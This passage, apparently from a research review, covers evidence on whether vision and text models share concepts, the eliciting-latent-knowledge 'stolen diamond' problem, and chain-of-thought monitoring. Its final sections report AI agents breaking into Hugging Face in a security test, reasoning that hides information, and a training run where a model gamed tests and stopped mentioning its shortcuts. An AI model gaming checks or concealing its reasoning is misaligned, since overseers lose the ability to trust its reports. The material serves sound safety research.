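| Lemonade | ice cube, diamond | ice cube, snowball | 1 of 2 |

The vision model puts the diamond next to the ice cube because both are clear and shiny. The text model puts it next to the watch because people write about both as valuables. The models share 8 of 12 neighbours, for a score of 0.67. Random lists would already score 0.40 on average, because each item has only five possible neighbours. For n items with k neighbours each, the chance level is k/(n − 1). Most published studies use 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their chance level is about 0.01.

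### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that capable models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. The paper likens photographs and sentences to those shadows, and proposes that a good enough model of either will recover the same world behind them.

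They give three reasons to expect this. A model that has to do many tasks well has fewer workable ways to represent its data than a model with one task. A bigger model is more likely to find the best of these, and neural networks tend to favour simple solutions.

They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. In this world, every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and no two events share either. A model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b becomes

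similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding the two close together. Suppose dogs turn up in 1% of moments, leads turn up in 1%, and both turn up together in 0.1%. That is ten times as often as chance would produce, so the logarithm is 2.3. A model of the pictures and a model of the sentences would both arrive at 2.3, because the underlying events are the same.

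Agreement was weaker on real photographs and captions. On 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, the agreement between vision and text models reached only 0.16, which is about sixteen times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. The size of the score impressed people less than the trend, in which better models of either kind agreed more closely with models of the other kind.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models of pictures and models of text can't converge completely, because words can't convey the whole experience of seeing a solar eclipse and a photograph can't convey a belief in free speech. They found that more detailed captions raised the score, which is consistent with missing information being part of the problem. They left open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong or weak agreement.

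Even strong agreement between models wouldn't prove that their representations reflect an underlying reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a more philosophical paper, accepts that different models' representations line up but calls the inference to an underlying reality unmotivated. Two models could agree for the more mundane reason that people tend to photograph and write about the same things, so both models learned from records of human interests. That would make the models easier to understand, but it would give no assurance that a model trained on data nobody had selected would form concepts people recognise.

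### Does the agreement hold up?

Some of the original evidence came from flawed measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that bigger models produce longer lists of numbers, and that some similarity measures rise with their length even when two models have nothing in common. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more layers that could match by chance. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that photographs no longer went with their own captions, measured the remaining similarity, and counted only the amount by which the true pairs exceeded it.

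After this correction, much of the trend in overall geometry disappeared. On one common measure, the correlation between a language model's quality and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. So better language models are more similar to vision models in which things they place close together, though not in how far apart they place them.

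A more damaging criticism is that the measured overlap shrinks as the test collection grows. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between a language model and DINOv2, a Meta vision model that learned from images without captions, on 1,024 Wikipedia images. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million images, the overlap fell to 0.008.

The paper's example of a car shows why the vision and text models agree less in larger collections. A collection of a thousand pictures may contain only a few cars, so both models will pick them as neighbours of any other car. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the text model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they no longer match. Having more candidates doesn't fully explain the drop, because pairs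 of vision models, and pairs of language models, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the large collections.

The overlap between vision and text stayed steady when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. In a collection of 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours, so the overlap shows little more than that both models separate broad categories such as cars and birds.

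Koepke and colleagues then tested whether better descriptions would close the gap. They had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, and compared how the models ranked pairs of images by similarity. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words. Across the whole collection, a vision model and a text model reached 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. Within a single ImageNet class, they reached 77% to 85%. This is a little hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the models share broad categories and differ in the details.

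They also found that newer language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think that poor captions are the cause. Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of what is in the picture. With careful human descriptions, the correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 after another model had cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clarity seems to matter more than length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores in school mathematics, a subject that photographs contain little information about.

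With the better captions, the overlap rose above 0.3, compared with roughly 0.5 for two models trained on the same kind of data. It was higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, even though CLIP learned by matching images with captions. This is good evidence against the claim that the trend has stopped. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 images, so their result doesn't address the finding that agreement collapses in larger collections.

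There is also reason to doubt that scale will ever bring full agreement between vision and text models. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of two city photographs that a vision model rates as nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.96. One caption describes red double-decker buses and the other a spire at night, and a text model gives the captions a similarity of only 0.44. The photographer and the caption writer recorded different things, and a bigger model can't change that. Gideoni and colleagues take this as evidence against complete convergence, but accept that partial agreement probably exists.

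### Billions of images and no captions

DINOv2's results show that a model can share some neighbourhoods with text models without having learned from captions. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained vision models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion web images alone. For comparison, they trained CLIP models of the same sizes on the same images with their captions. They tested each model of both kinds by attaching it to the language model Llama 3, training the combination on examples, and asking it questions about pictures.

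The CLIP models stopped improving at around 3 billion parameters. The captionless models kept improving, and from 5 billion parameters they did better than CLIP on average across 16 tests. Their agreement with language models on the Wikipedia images also rose with more training, most clearly between 2 billion and 8 billion images seen.

Models trained without captions still saw some language, because about half of the web images contained writing, such as on labels, signs and diagrams. When Fan and colleagues trained a model only on the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, its score on questions about charts and text rose from 26.8 to 40.4, ahead of the matching CLIP model's 36.1. The model had evidently learned something about written language from the images. Writing can't explain all of the results, because the captionless model trained on the unfiltered images already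 matched CLIP on general questions about pictures, at 72.8 against 72.2. But Llama 3 supplied the words in all these tests, so they show that the vision model's output contains the information needed to answer, in a form that a language model can learn to use.

For video, the broadest comparison is by Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, who tested 121 vision and language models. The highest agreement with text came from VideoMAEv2, which learned by filling in hidden parts of videos, with no captions. The result depended heavily on how much of the video and how many descriptions the models received. For VideoMAEv2, Zhu and colleagues fitted the formula

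score = 0.41 − 0.15 × frames^(−0.75) − 0.13 × captions^(−1.30)

The score is 0.26 with 16 frames and one caption, and 0.40 with 80 frames and captions by ten different people. The model is the same in both cases, so a low score may just mean that a one-sentence caption left out most of what happened in the clip.

| What was compared | Items | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Images and text, Wikipedia captions (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.135 |
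| Images and text, web captions (Koepke and colleagues) | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Images and text, careful captions (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | above 0.3 |
| Video and text, ten captions per clip (Zhu and colleagues) | 1,024 | about 0.4 |
| Two models of the same kind of data (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | about 0.5 |

VideoMAEv2 is not typical of video models, many of which agreed with text less than an image model that processed the frames one by one. The video generators agreed only weakly. Using 100,000 clips, Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between video and text also fell as the collection grew. High agreement with text does not guarantee an understanding of events, since VideoMAEv2 scored close to chance on the physics test IntPhys 2.

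### What the camera points at

Brain recordings allow models to be compared with people without using captions. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and the École Normale Supérieure, compares DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with existing recordings of brain activity in people looking at photographs. The researchers gave the model the same photographs and fitted a linear formula that predicts the brain activity from the numbers the model computed from them.

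Training raised the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity from 0.03 to 0.09. The correlation reached 0.45 at the best-predicted spot, which was in the visual part of the brain. The model quickly came to resemble the early visual areas, but it needed far more training to resemble the prefrontal cortex, which handles more abstract processing. Increasing model size from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters raised the average correlation slightly, from 0.096 to 0.107.

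In the most telling part of the study, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the same model on 10 million images each, one on ordinary human-centred photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images. The copy trained on ordinary photographs became the most brain-like. This suggests that a model trained without captions resembles people partly because it has seen the kinds of things people see. Training on footage from head-mounted cameras would probably also produce this likeness. Training on factory sensor data, radar or microscope images might not, although these are non-text data too.

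Brain studies of video models give less clear evidence. In *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026), a video generator's internal numbers for frames it was about to generate matched viewers' visual cortex better than its numbers for the video they had watched. That fits the old idea that brains predict what comes next. But video generators usually learn from captioned clips, so the result doesn't clearly show what models learn without language. *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025) found that models that handle several kinds of data matched both language and visual areas better than video-only models did, so the video-only models apparently lacked something useful for predicting brain activity.

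All of these studies fit a formula relating the model to brain activity. A good fit means that the model contains information related to that activity, but the model may not divide the world into the same things as the person in the scanner does.

### From a pattern to a word

Models trained without captions can distinguish many of the things people have names for. V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1% on ImageNet, and the best captionless model from Fan and colleagues scored 86.5%, the same as SigLIP, which learned from captions. For both models trained without captions, people supplied the names afterwards, along with many examples of each named thing.

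If vision and text models organised their concepts in the same way, we should be able to match some concepts between them and use those matches to infer the rest. This has worked between languages, where a mapping fitted on the representations of some English and Spanish words can translate words that weren't used to fit it.

Gideoni and colleagues ran an equivalent test with pictures. They joined a vision model to a 7-billion-parameter language model and trained the combined model on images with text, after removing every example of certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrella. The vision model had already learned from ImageNet labels to classify these objects, and the language model had learned the words for them. Yet the combined model named these objects in only 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when its training included them.

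The test may be a little harsh, because an answer counted only if it contained the right word. The model described a pizza as a large round pie with a crust, which is a fair description given that it had never connected pizzas with their name. It described an umbrella as a colourful kite. The larger model also did much better than a small one, which named the missing objects in 1.2% of pictures. Still, shared neighbourhoods evidently weren't enough to find the right word reliably.

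Relations between concepts carry over poorly too. In a text model, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 words and checked 15,455 such analogies. The right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for every text model they tested, but less than 45% of the time for every vision model. The vision models still did far better than guessing, which would succeed about 1% of the time. Many of the analogies concerned relations that photographs don't show, such as Paris being the capital of France.

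### Which one doesn't belong?

A model can organise objects much as other models do and still differ from people. To check for this, psychologists show people pictures of three objects and ask which is least like the other two. The answer depends on the whole set. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, since both are food, but if it is wine, the milk may pair with the wine instead. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes the start of THINGS, a collection of such judgements covering 1,854 objects. The collection has since grown to 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

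For a vision model, software calculates the similarity of each pair and picks the object that isn't in the closest pair. Suppose a model gives fox and starfish a similarity of 0.6, fox and cat 0.5, and cat and starfish 0.3. Fox and starfish are the closest pair, so the cat is the odd one out. For one set of photographs of these animals, most vision models do pick the cat, while most people pick the starfish. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) attributes this to superficial features such as texture and background colour.

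Their post introduced a Google DeepMind study published in *Nature* in November 2025. An earlier version, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), compared models with people on three types of question. The three things in each question were either very different from each other, all from one category, or two from one category and one from another. Guessing would score 33%. The team then retrained the models on human-like judgements and tested them again.

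| Objects in the set | Original models | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Some scores are higher than the agreement among people because the majority's answer counts as correct, and individuals don't always agree with the majority.

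The original models did worst at comparing broadly different things. They could tell one kind of animal from another, but they often represented a lizard as more similar to a plant of the same colour and texture than to other animals. The results suggest that a lack of language was not the cause, since the lowest score, 36%, belonged to a model trained on human category labels, and the highest, 57%, to DINOv2, which was trained without labels or captions. Training on labels rewards a model for telling categories apart, which it can do even if it represents lizards as similar to fruit.

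The THINGS photographs are too few to retrain a large model without damaging it, so Muttenthaler and colleagues first used the human judgements to fit a small adjustment to SigLIP. They then had the adjusted model make millions of odd-one-out choices on new images, and trained other models to reproduce those choices. This brought the models close to human agreement on all three types of question. On the broadest questions, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and how long people took to decide also rose from almost zero to about 0.5.

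The retrained models' organisation came from people, and partly from language, since SigLIP learned from captions. So this part of the study doesn't show what concepts a model would form by itself, though it does suggest that the models already contained the information needed for that organisation. An earlier study, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), found that a linear adjustment, which can only stretch, rotate and combine the numbers a model already produces, substantially improved agreement with people even on images it hadn't been fitted to. The retraining also made the models better at ordinary tasks, such as learning a new category from a single picture, where 32 of 40 comparisons improved, so developers would have a practical reason to do it.

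### Does language make a model's concepts more human?

Language seems to help slightly at most. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learned from text and images together. These models did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones. A chat model can also take the test as a multiple-choice question. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) instructs the model to ignore the background, which removes one source of the starfish mistake.

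Text models have a different weakness. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models' ratings were close to people's on qualities such as emotion, but further off on what things look and feel like and how people move to use them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the study links to its training on images. The improvement extended to touch, which images don't record directly. Current models may well have narrowed the gap, but the pattern fits Fei-Fei Li's argument that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world.

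A system that learned from both text and video might therefore form concepts closer to people's than one that learned from either alone. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) offers some support for this. It reports that separately trained vision and language models share distinctions that follow human judgements.

### Back to the stolen diamond

In all these experiments, the pictures show the thing in question. The captions describe what is visible, the odd-one-out sets contain photographs of whole objects, and the brain recordings come from people looking at the same images as the model. The experiments provide good evidence for similar neighbourhoods at the level of broad categories, and for shared named concepts provided that people supply examples. They provide little evidence about things the camera doesn't show, such as a theft that happens out of view.

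The agreement is also weakest for distinctions like whether a theft has happened. A vault with a real diamond and a vault with a convincing fake belong to the same broad category, and the difference between them is the kind of detail that gets lost in a large collection. Even text models often group sentences by subject rather than by what happened. Zhu and colleagues tested captions about coloured circles appearing one after the other, such as "a red circle appears after a blue circle". The nearest neighbour was usually the same sentence with the colours swapped, which describes the opposite order. By the same logic, "the guard arrived before the thief" would sit beside "the thief arrived before the guard".

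Researchers could test this directly in simulation by creating pairs of vault scenes that end with identical footage, with the diamond still there in one scene and gone in the other. They would give a video predictor the full sequence of actions and compare its internal numbers for the final moment across scenes. If those numbers reflected only the footage, about half of a theft's nearest neighbours (the scenes with the most similar numbers) would be other thefts. If they mainly reflected whether the diamond was missing, nearly all of them would be. A result near one half would be harder to interpret, because the information could be present but too faint to affect which scenes count as neighbours.

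Even a perfect result would show only that the predictor represents the diamond's absence. "Stolen" also means that someone took it without permission. Testing for that would require scenes in which a jeweller, with the owner's consent, removes the diamond for cleaning. The pedestal would be empty in both cases, and training a model only to predict footage does little to make it distinguish the jeweller from the thief unless the difference affects what the camera will show next.

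## How would each kind of training affect our ability to find out what a model knows?

Even if the vault's predictor represents the diamond as gone, the owner still needs a way to put that information into words. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand.

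### Two reporters with the same score

This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator reports the predictor's conclusions in human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. The table shows how each would answer the question about the pedestal.

| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Trainer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
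| The diamond sits in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it past the camera | No | No | No |
| Someone tapes a crooked photograph of it over the lens | No | No | No |
| A plan nobody can follow replaces the camera feed with a perfect forgery | No | Yes | None that anyone could trust |

Both reporters match every label in the first three rows, so their loss is identical. More scenes of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them, because people can label a scene reliably only if they can tell what happened in it, and in those scenes a person's belief and the truth are the same.

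Any labelling mistake people make further favours the simulator. Suppose the trainers label 10,000 scenes and get ten wrong because they missed a sleight of hand. The simulator matches those ten labels, since it predicts what a person would say. A direct translator that gives the truth a probability of 99% gives the trainers' answer only 1%, which adds 4.6 to its loss for each of the ten scenes.

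Training would not necessarily produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating is the most natural way for a reporter to answer, because the predictor has already computed what is happening in the scene, but they don't want to rely on this.

### Translating by way of the camera

Paul Christiano has also argued that the simulator may be simpler than the direct translator when a model and a person represent the world differently. A person might think in terms of solid objects, while the predictor tracks small parts that move continuously. The direct translator then needs a map from the predictor's states of the world to the person's, and that map could be very complicated.

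There is a way round it. The predictor can already turn its states into footage, and a model of human beliefs can turn footage into what a person would conclude:

direct: predictor's state → c → person's state → answer

indirect: predictor's state → footage → person's conclusion → answer

In symbols, the indirect route replaces c(s′) with

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

where s′ is a state in the predictor's world, O′(s′) is the footage it would produce, O(s) is the footage a person would expect from state s, and P is how likely the person finds each state.

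Training tends to favour simpler solutions, so it matters whether c or the person's picture of the world takes more information to specify. Christiano suspected that c does, because people build their picture by looking for simple explanations of what they see, whereas nothing forces the map between two pictures to be simple. But he called the argument shaky and allowed that c might be simple.

We might be able to tell the two routes apart by comparing their answers on a series of forged camera feeds, each slightly better than the last. The direct map would label every feed forged, while the indirect map would switch abruptly to "the diamond is there" once a viewer could no longer spot the flaw, even though almost nothing had changed in the vault. Christiano hoped to train against such jumps. But it is hard to define which of the predictor's states are close to each other without going through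 the person's picture of the world, which is the route he wanted to rule out.

### One vault, four training paths

Nobody has trained the vault predictor in several ways and compared the results, so what follows is inference from Christiano's argument and from experiments on real models.

Suppose the developers start with a finished language model and add images and vault footage later. The model would first learn human concepts from text, including many accounts of theft, forgery and insurance fraud. To build a translator, the developers could compare the model's internal numbers for stories in which someone steals a diamond and stories in which nobody does, then look for the same difference when the model processes footage. This works only if the model uses the same internal pattern for a theft it reads about and a theft it predicts. Adding images late makes that less certain, since Han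 and colleagues found that models with more text training gave less attention to images. The model might answer from what usually happens in stories about vaults, or it might keep track of the camera's wiring in terms that no story contains.

If developers train a model on text and video together from scratch, both shape its concepts at the same time. A translator could then draw on a huge number of clips paired with descriptions. But people who caption clips have usually seen only the clip, so their captions record what a viewer would believe. They would caption a convincing fake "a diamond on a pedestal". A billion captions like that would teach the model to link footage to viewers' beliefs, which is the link a human simulator needs. Better descriptions would come from sources with more information than the camera captured, such as a police report filed with the security footage or a computer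 simulation that logs where every object really was. What the model learns from video might also stay separate from what it learns from text. In Tong and colleagues' design, text and visual tokens go through separate feed-forward networks, and what the visual networks learn may be hard to reach through words.

On the third path, the predictor learns from video and the developers attach a language model afterwards, as Meta did with V-JEPA 2. Human concepts enter first through people's choice of footage and later through the labelled examples that connect the two models. The translator depends on those examples, so missing labels can seriously limit it. When Gideoni and colleagues left pizzas out of the connecting stage, for example, their model usually couldn't name a pizza. "Tampered with" would presumably be harder, because successful tampering leaves no visible sign. The attached language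 model also already contains a full set of human beliefs, and it could base its answers on the predicted footage while ignoring everything else the predictor has learned.

This path may still have an advantage, because the developers could leave out the language model and fit a classifier with only a few thousand parameters to the predictor's internal numbers. Such a classifier would be too small to contain a model of human beliefs. It could imitate a viewer only if the predictor had already learned what viewers believe, and that knowledge is less useful for predicting footage alone than for predicting text.

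The last path is text first, followed by heavy reinforcement learning. The model learns human concepts from the text, and practice then changes how it uses them. Developers could build a translator from the same stories as on the first path and also read the model's written reasoning, the steps it writes down before it answers or acts. But if the vault system's score comes from people's ratings of the footage, practice rewards plans that fool the camera and doesn't reward the model for explaining them. A pattern that meant "stolen" before the practice might no longer mean that afterwards.

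### Would every learner discover diamonds?

The differences between these paths would matter much less if all four led to the same concepts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed that they largely would. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, the concepts people use are summaries that the structure of the world makes useful, so very different learners should find them too.

The mathematical version starts with many observations, x₁ to xₙ, such as the frames of a video. A natural abstraction is a short summary F that captures what they have in common, so that the observations are nearly independent once F is known:

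P(x₁, …, xₙ | F) ≈ P(x₁ | F) × … × P(xₙ | F)

Frames from the vault resemble each other because they show the same diamond, walls and lamp. Once you know the diamond's shape and position and the lighting, seeing one frame barely helps you predict another. A model needs roughly this information to predict the footage well, whatever else it has learned.

Wentworth also sketched how this could reveal a forgery. Suppose 5% of diamonds have a visible scratch in a certain place. If the predictor predicts that the same diamond will stay in view, a scratch in an early frame raises the probability of a scratch in a late frame from 5% to nearly 100%. If it predicts that someone will swap in a picture of a flawless diamond, the early scratch doesn't change its prediction for the late frame. This would suggest that the predictor represents the diamond and the picture as different objects, even though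 a person would see a diamond both times. The test would fail if the forger copied the scratch.

The sketch left two problems open. First, the calculation gives a single summary that mixes the diamond, walls and lighting together, and Wentworth didn't yet have a way to separate them. Second, and a bigger obstacle to questioning the predictor, an efficient predictor might not calculate what happens off screen if it can forecast the picture without doing so. It would then have no hidden knowledge to report, though we might still be able to find out what happened by running its model of the world forward.

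The hypothesis makes testable predictions about the four paths. The predictions in this table are inferences, since Wentworth's sketch doesn't compare kinds of training data.

| Training path | What the hypothesis predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Text first, images added | Footage activates concepts the model learned from words | The model builds a second set of concepts for images |
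| Text and video together | One internal pattern serves the word and the sight | Separate patterns persist as models grow |
| Video first, language late | A few labelled examples are enough to name a concept | Each concept needs many labels, or none works reliably |
| Text first, then reinforcement learning | Practice adds concepts but keeps the old ones | Patterns fitted before the practice stop working |

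The measured agreement between image models and text models fits the hypothesis for broad categories and gives it little support for fine distinctions.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not cover the concepts the owner cares about. Which summaries are useful depends on what the learner observes. A model trained on video could therefore find the diamond but have no concept of theft, which depends on permission. Some concepts also depend on what people value. If a jeweller recuts a famous diamond, a buyer of gemstones would say it is still there, while a historian might say it has been lost. Regularities in the footage could not show which of these meanings a person asking about the diamond has in mind.

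A more general objection is that an advanced model may outgrow human concepts whatever data it started with. Doctors two centuries ago learned that bad air causes disease, and later doctors dropped the idea because bacteria explained more. A model that learned every human concept from text might likewise replace them with concepts that explain more, particularly after long practice at problems people can't solve. In that case, the choice between text and video would affect only which concepts the model starts with.

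Christiano gives a partial answer, using a similar example. To someone with no concept of bacteria, Alice's cough looks like random bad luck, and a translation into that person's terms leaves out the bacteria. But the person can still ask whether Alice will get better. Christiano tentatively thinks that events we can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we can understand. An honest reporter could answer questions about those consequences, even if it couldn't explain their cause. This helps only if the reporter is a direct translator, so it doesn't solve the original problem.

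### Is a model raised on text easier to question?

It is tempting to conclude that language-first training is safer, because the model at least knows what our words mean. Christiano's comparison suggests a more careful way to put it. Training has to add whatever a reporter needs that the model doesn't already contain:

cost of the direct translator = information in c that the model lacks

cost of the human simulator = information about human beliefs that the model lacks

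Reading trillions of words makes both c and the human simulator easier to learn. The model picks up some of c because it has to connect words to whatever it uses to represent the world. It also learns in great detail what people notice, what they overlook and what they conclude from a photograph, since people write about all of this constantly. After that, it may have almost nothing left to learn in order to simulate a human. If text helps the model learn the human simulator more than it helps it learn c, then training on text favors the simulator more than training on video alone would. This is an inference, and no experiment on the vault problem has settled it.

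Training on text also has an advantage, which is that it probably teaches a model to represent the difference between belief and truth, and a direct translator needs that. Detective stories, court reports and newspaper corrections all describe people who believed one thing while another was true. To predict the last chapter of a detective story, a model has to keep track of both what the inspector believes and who did it. But a reporter still has to report what is true rather than what a person believes, and the training labels don't show which of the two it should report.

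Researchers could test the usual assumption, that it is easier to find out what a text-trained model knows than what a video-trained one knows, in a simulated vault where a log records whether the diamond is there. For each kind of predictor, they would train a reporter on the easy scenes, then ask it about forgeries that no viewer could detect. If the text-trained predictor's reporter wrongly reported that the diamond was there more often than the video-trained one's, the assumption would be wrong for that case. Until someone runs such a test, the better reason to prefer language-first models is that people can read some of their reasoning.

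### What practice does to written reasoning

Developers already rely on monitoring models' written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls it one of the most effective ways to oversee current systems. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running.

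For the monitor to work, the reasoning has to be readable and match the calculation that produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores these on separate scales from 0 to 4, one for whether a person can follow the text and one for whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in a language the user can't read may score 0 on the first scale and 4 on the second.

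Readable reasoning can mislead in several ways, according to Davies and Bearman. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words mean little. Or it may hide information in its exact choice of words. Researchers can check for hidden information by paraphrasing the reasoning and seeing whether the model then does worse.

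Reinforcement learning could plausibly cause all of this, because its usual score depends only on the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write the expected score for a question x with the correct answer y as

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

where π is the model's probability and the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning z. The reasoning counts only through the answer it leads to. If a string of nonsense leads to the right answer as often as clear English does, it earns the same score. Sullivan and Koller prove that such training puts no upper limit on how far a model's language can drift from people's. Training a model to imitate worked examples does set a limit, because the examples include the reasoning.

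They also prove that limiting the drift limits the score, and conclude that monitoring may have to get worse as models advance. That conclusion goes further than the theorem supports. Their measure of drift compares probabilities for the reasoning and the answer together, so greater accuracy alone can count as drift. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time and make the same mistake the other 10%. A model that makes that mistake once in a thousand tries has a drift of 0.37, and one that makes it once in a billion has a drift of 1.75, even if both models write exactly as people do. Sullivan and Koller reply that if the same words lead to different answers, the meaning of the words must have changed. For problems that people usually get wrong, the model needs new reasoning, but that reasoning can still be in plain English.

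Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small models on school mathematics, by imitation and by reinforcement learning, and had other models guess each answer from part of the reasoning without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, which could hardly solve the problems beforehand, reasoning learned through reinforcement was harder to follow than reasoning learned through imitation, even when they compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. So the drift seems to come from learning something new, not from reinforcement learning as such. Separate runs of the same Llama or Gemma model also drifted in different directions, which made them worse at following each other's reasoning, so a developer can't count on a model from one run to interpret a model from another. But these models had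 at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained on a single dataset, and their reasoning never became as garbled as some that researchers have found in frontier systems.

Larger models show similar signs. Sullivan and Koller note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, and that penalizing this made its reasoning easier to read but its answers worse. They also cite a 2025 finding that deleting seemingly meaningless passages from frontier models' reasoning considerably harmed performance, so the passages evidently helped the models in some way that readers couldn't see.

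### Models that need to write less

The models of late 2026 can also do more without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as Davies and Bearman quote it, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and a much larger set of tasks that Astra can do this way. Astra is also much better than its predecessors at changing what it writes when instructed to. A model would need this skill to hide its reasoning on purpose, but having the skill doesn't mean that Astra does so.

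Astra's design may be part of the cause. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that the model passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it reason further before writing each token. OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed the reports.

Heavy practice is therefore only one of the causes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without writing when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If so, the first training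 path loses some of its advantage too, even with little reinforcement learning.

Google's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon is milder. It found the model harder to monitor than earlier ones, but its reasoning still legible and informative. According to Davies and Bearman, Google also judged that Argon controls its reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro does, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. This comparison offers limited reassurance because, as Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model. Cheng adds that nobody noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released because the test didn't exist yet.

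### When training punishes candour

Developers might try to fix bad reasoning by penalising it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google did this by accident. One training run penalised the model for earning the score without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. The penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

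According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

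The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This result resembles the vault problem, though that comparison is this report's inference, not Google's. The penalty favored reasoning that would look acceptable to a reader, and the model learned to write more of it. A human simulator comes from the same kind of pressure, since it also scores well by matching what an observer would believe.

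If written reasoning becomes uninformative, developers will have to look for what a model knows in its internal numbers, and the kind of training will matter again. Models trained on language first have a practical and easily tested advantage here. A developer can save a copy of the model before reinforcement learning, find its internal patterns for "stolen" or "tampered with", and check every few days of training whether they still pick out the right scenes. If they stop, the developer at least learns when the model's concepts began to change. A model trained on video alone offers no such starting point until someone supplies labels.
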